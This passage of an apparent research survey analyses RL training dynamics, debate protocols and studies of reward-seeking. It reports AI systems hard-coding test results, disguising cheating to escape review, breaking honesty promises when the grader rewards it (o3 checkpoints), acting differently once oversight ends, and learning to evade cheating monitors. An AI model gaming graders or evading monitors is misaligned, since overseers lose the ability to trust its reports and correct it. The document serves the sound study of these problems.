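Even if the AI occasionally tries F, it may first learn to do T most of the time. Suppose the company uses the secret fourth date from earlier, so that F earns 1, T earns 0.6 on average and doing nothing (N) earns 0. The AI starts by choosing F 0.1 percent of the time, T 20 percent and N the rest. In the simplest version of these dynamics, with a learning rate of 0.01, T overtakes N after about 230 steps, but F doesn't overtake T until about step 1,300. A developer who stopped training after 500 steps would have an AI that did T 81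 percent of the time and F 3 percent.

Which behaviour the AI learns also depends on its skill. F earns 1 because it is a successful repair, but an AI still learning to program will fail at some repairs. If half of them fail and earn nothing, trying to repair the bug earns 0.5 on average, less than T's 0.6. Training then makes honest attempts rarer, so the AI gets less practice at them. The company could start with easier bugs or show the AI examples of good repairs. Either could change which behaviour the AI learns, though not which one is strictly optimal.

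Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* studies similar "rich-get-richer" effects and how they depend on the model's starting point. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* applies the argument to motivations, meaning high-level features inside the model that shape its choice of words. If the AI never explores a motivation, the reward never evaluates it.

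An AI that never discovers T can't learn it, but this protection weakens as training gets longer and models get better at finding shortcuts.

### Debaters who must learn what convinces the judge

The complexity results assume that Alice and Bob can predict the judge's reactions. In training, they must learn from the verdicts what convinces the judge. Lechner and colleagues model this as an online learning problem, in which questions arrive one at a time. Alice proposes a yes-or-no answer, she and Bob exchange arguments, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters know which rules the judge might be following, but not which one it is. They never see the correct answer. A round counts as a mistake if Alice's answer is wrong.

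Each of the possible rules would work perfectly if the debaters knew it, because Alice could then defend the right answer against any reply. But learning can still fail if Bob doesn't rebut Alice when he could. In one example, the same question comes up every round and Alice chooses between two arguments. If she uses the strong one, the judge reaches the right answer whatever Bob replies. If she uses the weak one, the judge gives whichever answer Bob's reply supports. Alice doesn't know the right answer or which argument is strong, so she picks an answer and an argument at random and changes her choice only when she loses.

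If Bob always opposes her, Alice loses 1.5 rounds on average before she settles on the right answer with the strong argument. If he always gives in, she has a one in four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the weak argument, in which case she wins every round and never switches to the right answer.

A Bob who gives in can count as an optimal player. If his objective is to lose as few rounds as possible in the worst case, all his strategies tie, because Alice might have an unbeatable argument every time. Lechner and colleagues therefore propose counting only the losses Bob could have avoided, which they call his regret. They prove that the number of mistakes never exceeds the sum of the two debaters' regrets. The fixed default rewards in Agarwal and colleagues' coding experiment had a similar weakness, and the auditor almost stopped auditing.

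Minimizing worst-case regret doesn't always lead to learning either. In another example, the debaters don't know the answer to one special question, and the judge always decides it correctly, whatever they argue. There is also an endless supply of ordinary questions whose answer is always "no", but Alice has to guess which of two arguments will work on each new one, and Bob beats her half the time. If only ordinary questions come up, she can't avoid losing half the rounds on average.

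A strategy that also tosses a coin on the special question every time, ignoring earlier verdicts, has the same worst case, so it is optimal by this measure. Yet Alice will be wrong half the time if the special question keeps coming up, while two cooperating debaters would be wrong about it at most once.

The proof shows only that opposing debaters need not learn in this case, although Lechner and colleagues describe them as unable to. An Alice who remembered the first verdict would never repeat the mistake, but she would do no better in the worst case, so the objective doesn't favour her over the Alice in their example, who doesn't learn. If training instead rewarded Alice for every round she won, remembering would earn her more whenever the special question came up again.

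They suggest that cooperating AIs might be a promising alternative to opposing ones. But their cooperating debaters already share the goal of making few mistakes, and a developer who never sees the right answers can't reward that goal directly. Suppose the developer instead rewarded both debaters whenever the judge agreed with Alice. In the example with the strong and weak arguments, Alice could give the wrong answer with the weak argument, Bob could support her, and both would earn the full reward. Cooperation might help debaters learn faster, but the result doesn't show how to train them to aim for the truth.

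### Wrong verdicts during training

At equilibrium, a judge who errs with probability e reduces the reward gap for honesty to 1 − 2e, so rare errors do little harm. Lechner and colleagues show that these errors can do much more harm while the debaters are still learning.

In one of their examples, every question has the same unknown answer. The debaters choose between two arguments each, and one of the four combinations leads the judge to the wrong verdict. If cooperating debaters choose their arguments at random, three verdicts in four are right. If they always propose the majority verdict so far, they make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however many questions there are. But if a third of the verdicts are corrupted and always wrong, the probability of a right verdict falls to 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, and the verdicts give no information about the answer. The debaters can then only guess, so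 they are wrong half the time, which is 1.5 mistakes for every corrupted verdict.

The ratio can be much worse. Suppose there is a single question and 400 possible arguments. Either the answer is "no" and no argument will convince the judge otherwise, or the answer is "yes" and exactly one argument will convince the judge. Cooperating debaters can test two arguments per round, so they need 200 rounds to test them all. If they alternate between proposing "yes" and "no" during those rounds, they make 100 mistakes.

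Suppose next that the judge may overlook the convincing argument up to ten times. The debaters then have to try every argument 11 times before they can rule out "yes", so the same strategy can make 1,100 mistakes, a thousand more than when every verdict is right. Suppose the debaters could get by with d mistakes if every verdict were right. Lechner and colleagues prove that, for some problems, k wrong verdicts force any strategy to make a number of mistakes proportional to kd. They also give a randomized strategy that makes at most 16kd mistakes on average.

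In ordinary online learning, the learner sees the correct label after each prediction, except in k cases where the label is wrong. The best methods then make about k extra mistakes, plus a term that grows only with the square root of k. Debate is more fragile because a verdict on one exchange of arguments may give little information about the answer.

These are worst cases, in which the errors fall where they do the most damage. Random errors by a judge would probably do less harm. Still, two protocols with equally accurate judges and equal reward gaps may differ greatly in how much wrong verdicts disrupt learning, and a ranking by optimal behaviour would give them the same rank.

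### Experiments that train debaters

Most early experiments on debate used models not trained to debate. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) describes one by Kenton and colleagues, in which debate beat consultancy but improved only a little on the judge working alone. Kenton and colleagues suspected that the lack of training partly explained the small improvement.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael tested this in 2024 by training language models to win debates with copies of themselves over the answers to questions. They used a variant of direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better of two outputs. Hammond and Adam-Day report that training the debaters made the judge more accurate, but training consultants to persuade the judge did not. The trained debaters also argued better, as measured by their use of quotations.

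The incentive analysis predicts this contrast. When Alice has an opponent who can expose a lie, practice at winning should push her towards answers she can defend. A consultant has no opponent, so practice pushes it towards whatever the judge finds convincing. The experiment is more informative about incentives than comparing judge accuracy among untrained models, because it shows which way further training moves each protocol. But it covered only question answering, and judge accuracy is still an indirect measure of incentives.

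In a related 2024 experiment, Kirchner and colleagues trained models over several rounds of reinforcement learning in which a prover tried to convince a verifier. The helpful prover became more accurate, and the verifier became harder to fool with adversarial attacks.

Hammond and Adam-Day study verifiers that learn from examples with known answers how to question a more powerful prover, in tasks such as deciding whether a program meets its specification. They prove that, in the simple game Kirchner and colleagues used, the verifier can be unreliable at an equilibrium, and a reliable verifier need not be part of one. Training could therefore reach an equilibrium and still leave a verifier that a dishonest prover can fool.

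They also distinguish training a verifier to be right on average from training it to do well in the worst case. Developers almost always train for average accuracy, which can leave errors for a prover to exploit.

### Doing the right thing to please the grader

Two AIs that both learn to do F on every training task may do it for different reasons. One repairs the bug because the company wants it repaired, while the other does so because it expects the grader to catch anything else. Both get the same reward under any rule that scores their behaviour in training, but only the first can be relied on when the grader is absent.

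Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, calls the second AI reward-seeking and distinguishes this from reward hacking, which means earning a high reward through actions the designers didn't intend. An AI that considers hard-coding the test results, decides a grader would probably notice, and writes a proper solution instead is reward-seeking but not reward hacking. If it decides the grader wouldn't notice and hard-codes the results, it is doing both.

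To measure reward-seeking, researchers have to separate what the AI thinks the grader wants from what it thinks people want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) did this by training models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy of a model learned that the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, and a second copy learned the reverse. If each copy writes code in the style it learned the grader prefers, the model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader.

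The two preferences had to be opposed. When the researchers instilled only one preference at a time in preliminary tests, models assumed that other people shared it. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain style of code and concluded that the leadership must favour it too. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a model might disbelieve them or recognise a test.

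They checked the method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. They then applied it to checkpoints from a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users and developers as training went on, although the trend was stronger on some tasks than others. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, its choices changed comparatively little.

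In another test, the model had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to be honest and breaking it to finish a task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each condition, the documents said OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late model therefore broke its promise most often when it believed its developers valued honesty. The exact rates are harder to interpret than the differences, because the documents seem to have made the model think more about honesty in general.

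Training a model to cheat strengthened the effect. With gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

The finding may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase with the amount of reinforcement learning and with a model's awareness of its situation, which might explain the difference. The effect could also be specific to the OpenAI models they studied.

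When we compare protocols, "strictly optimal" therefore applies only to situations where the protocol operates. If we define a behaviour to include what the AI would do after all oversight has ended, F ties with "F until oversight ends, then T" under all four protocols. A perfect judge doesn't break the tie, and neither do more varied training tasks if the AI correctly anticipates what the grader will reward on each one. The company can extend the incentive by continuing to audit and retrain the AI after deployment. Even a reward-seeking AI then has a reason to do F, at least wherever it thinks an audit is possible.

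### Which tendencies spread

Ties in training may also break in a predictable direction. Suppose a fraction q of the AI's attempts have some trait, such as reasoning about the grader. If each attempt's probability grows in proportion to its reward minus the average, as in the example with F, T and N, one training step changes q by

learning rate × q(1 − q) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it).

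During training, a trait spreads if the attempts that have it do better on average, even if the trait isn't the cause. It spreads fastest when about half of the attempts have it. Because training compares averages over what the AI currently does, a trait can spread even when the best possible behaviour with it earns exactly as much reward as the best possible behaviour without it.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It is meant to measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test claims they now debate informally. Van der Weij and colleagues report that experiments with several models and training methods support the framework. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing,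 more varied training favours strategies that work across many kinds of task, such as seeking reward.

Training on a wider variety of tasks might favour reward-seeking over habits that help with only one kind of task. If a training run spreads 100,000 attempts evenly over 1,000 kinds of task, a habit that helps with only one kind can be reinforced in 100 attempts, while working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all 100,000. With only ten kinds of task, the specialised habit could be reinforced in 10,000 attempts. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking become dominant even when it starts out very rare. A commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out that useful skills such as arithmetic also carry over between tasks, so a trait that spreads in this way need not be harmful.

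If the prediction is right, a protocol that looks good on each task separately could still favour a reward-seeking AI over an honest one, because reward-seeking is quicker to learn. The honest AI would earn just as much once it had learned every task, but training might never get that far. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several motivations that earn the maximum reward in training. It also says that such motivations are far from certain to arise, since some training techniques can bring the reward for well-intentioned behaviour close to the maximum.

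### What the optimum still predicts

The optimum still matters because it shows which way further training pushes. In the simple dynamics above, each step multiplies the odds of one behaviour over another by about e^(learning rate × gap). A small gap that favours the worse behaviour may therefore do no visible harm at first but make that behaviour dominant after many more steps.

The disguised cheating (D) from the analysis of process supervision is an example. When the reviewer flagged D only 3 percent of the time, D's expected reward was 0.97 and F's was 0.95. Suppose the AI starts with one D for every hundred F's, and the learning rate is 0.01. After 10,000 steps there are only about seven D's for every hundred F's, and the company may think its protocol works. After 50,000 steps there are about 220 D's for every F. A company that stopped the experiment early would have drawn the wrong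 conclusion, but it could have predicted the outcome from the start by comparing expected rewards.

The o3 results are consistent with this, since the later model followed what it believed the grader rewarded much more closely than the earlier one did. The analysis is therefore more reliable when it finds a problem with a protocol than when it finds none. If a protocol rewards D more than F, better search and longer training are likely to make the problem worse. If it rewards F most, the AI still has to find F, get enough reward from its early attempts to keep trying, and carry the behaviour over to new situations.

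Developers can also weaken the link between reward and learning on purpose. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) use a monitor to detect cheating during training. Penalising the AI for detected cheating can teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses, so they instead confine what it learns from that cheating to a separate set of parameters, which they remove afterwards. In their experiments this prevented cheating, including some that the monitor couldn't detect, and the models still learned the intended task. They have tried the method only on small models with simple monitors.
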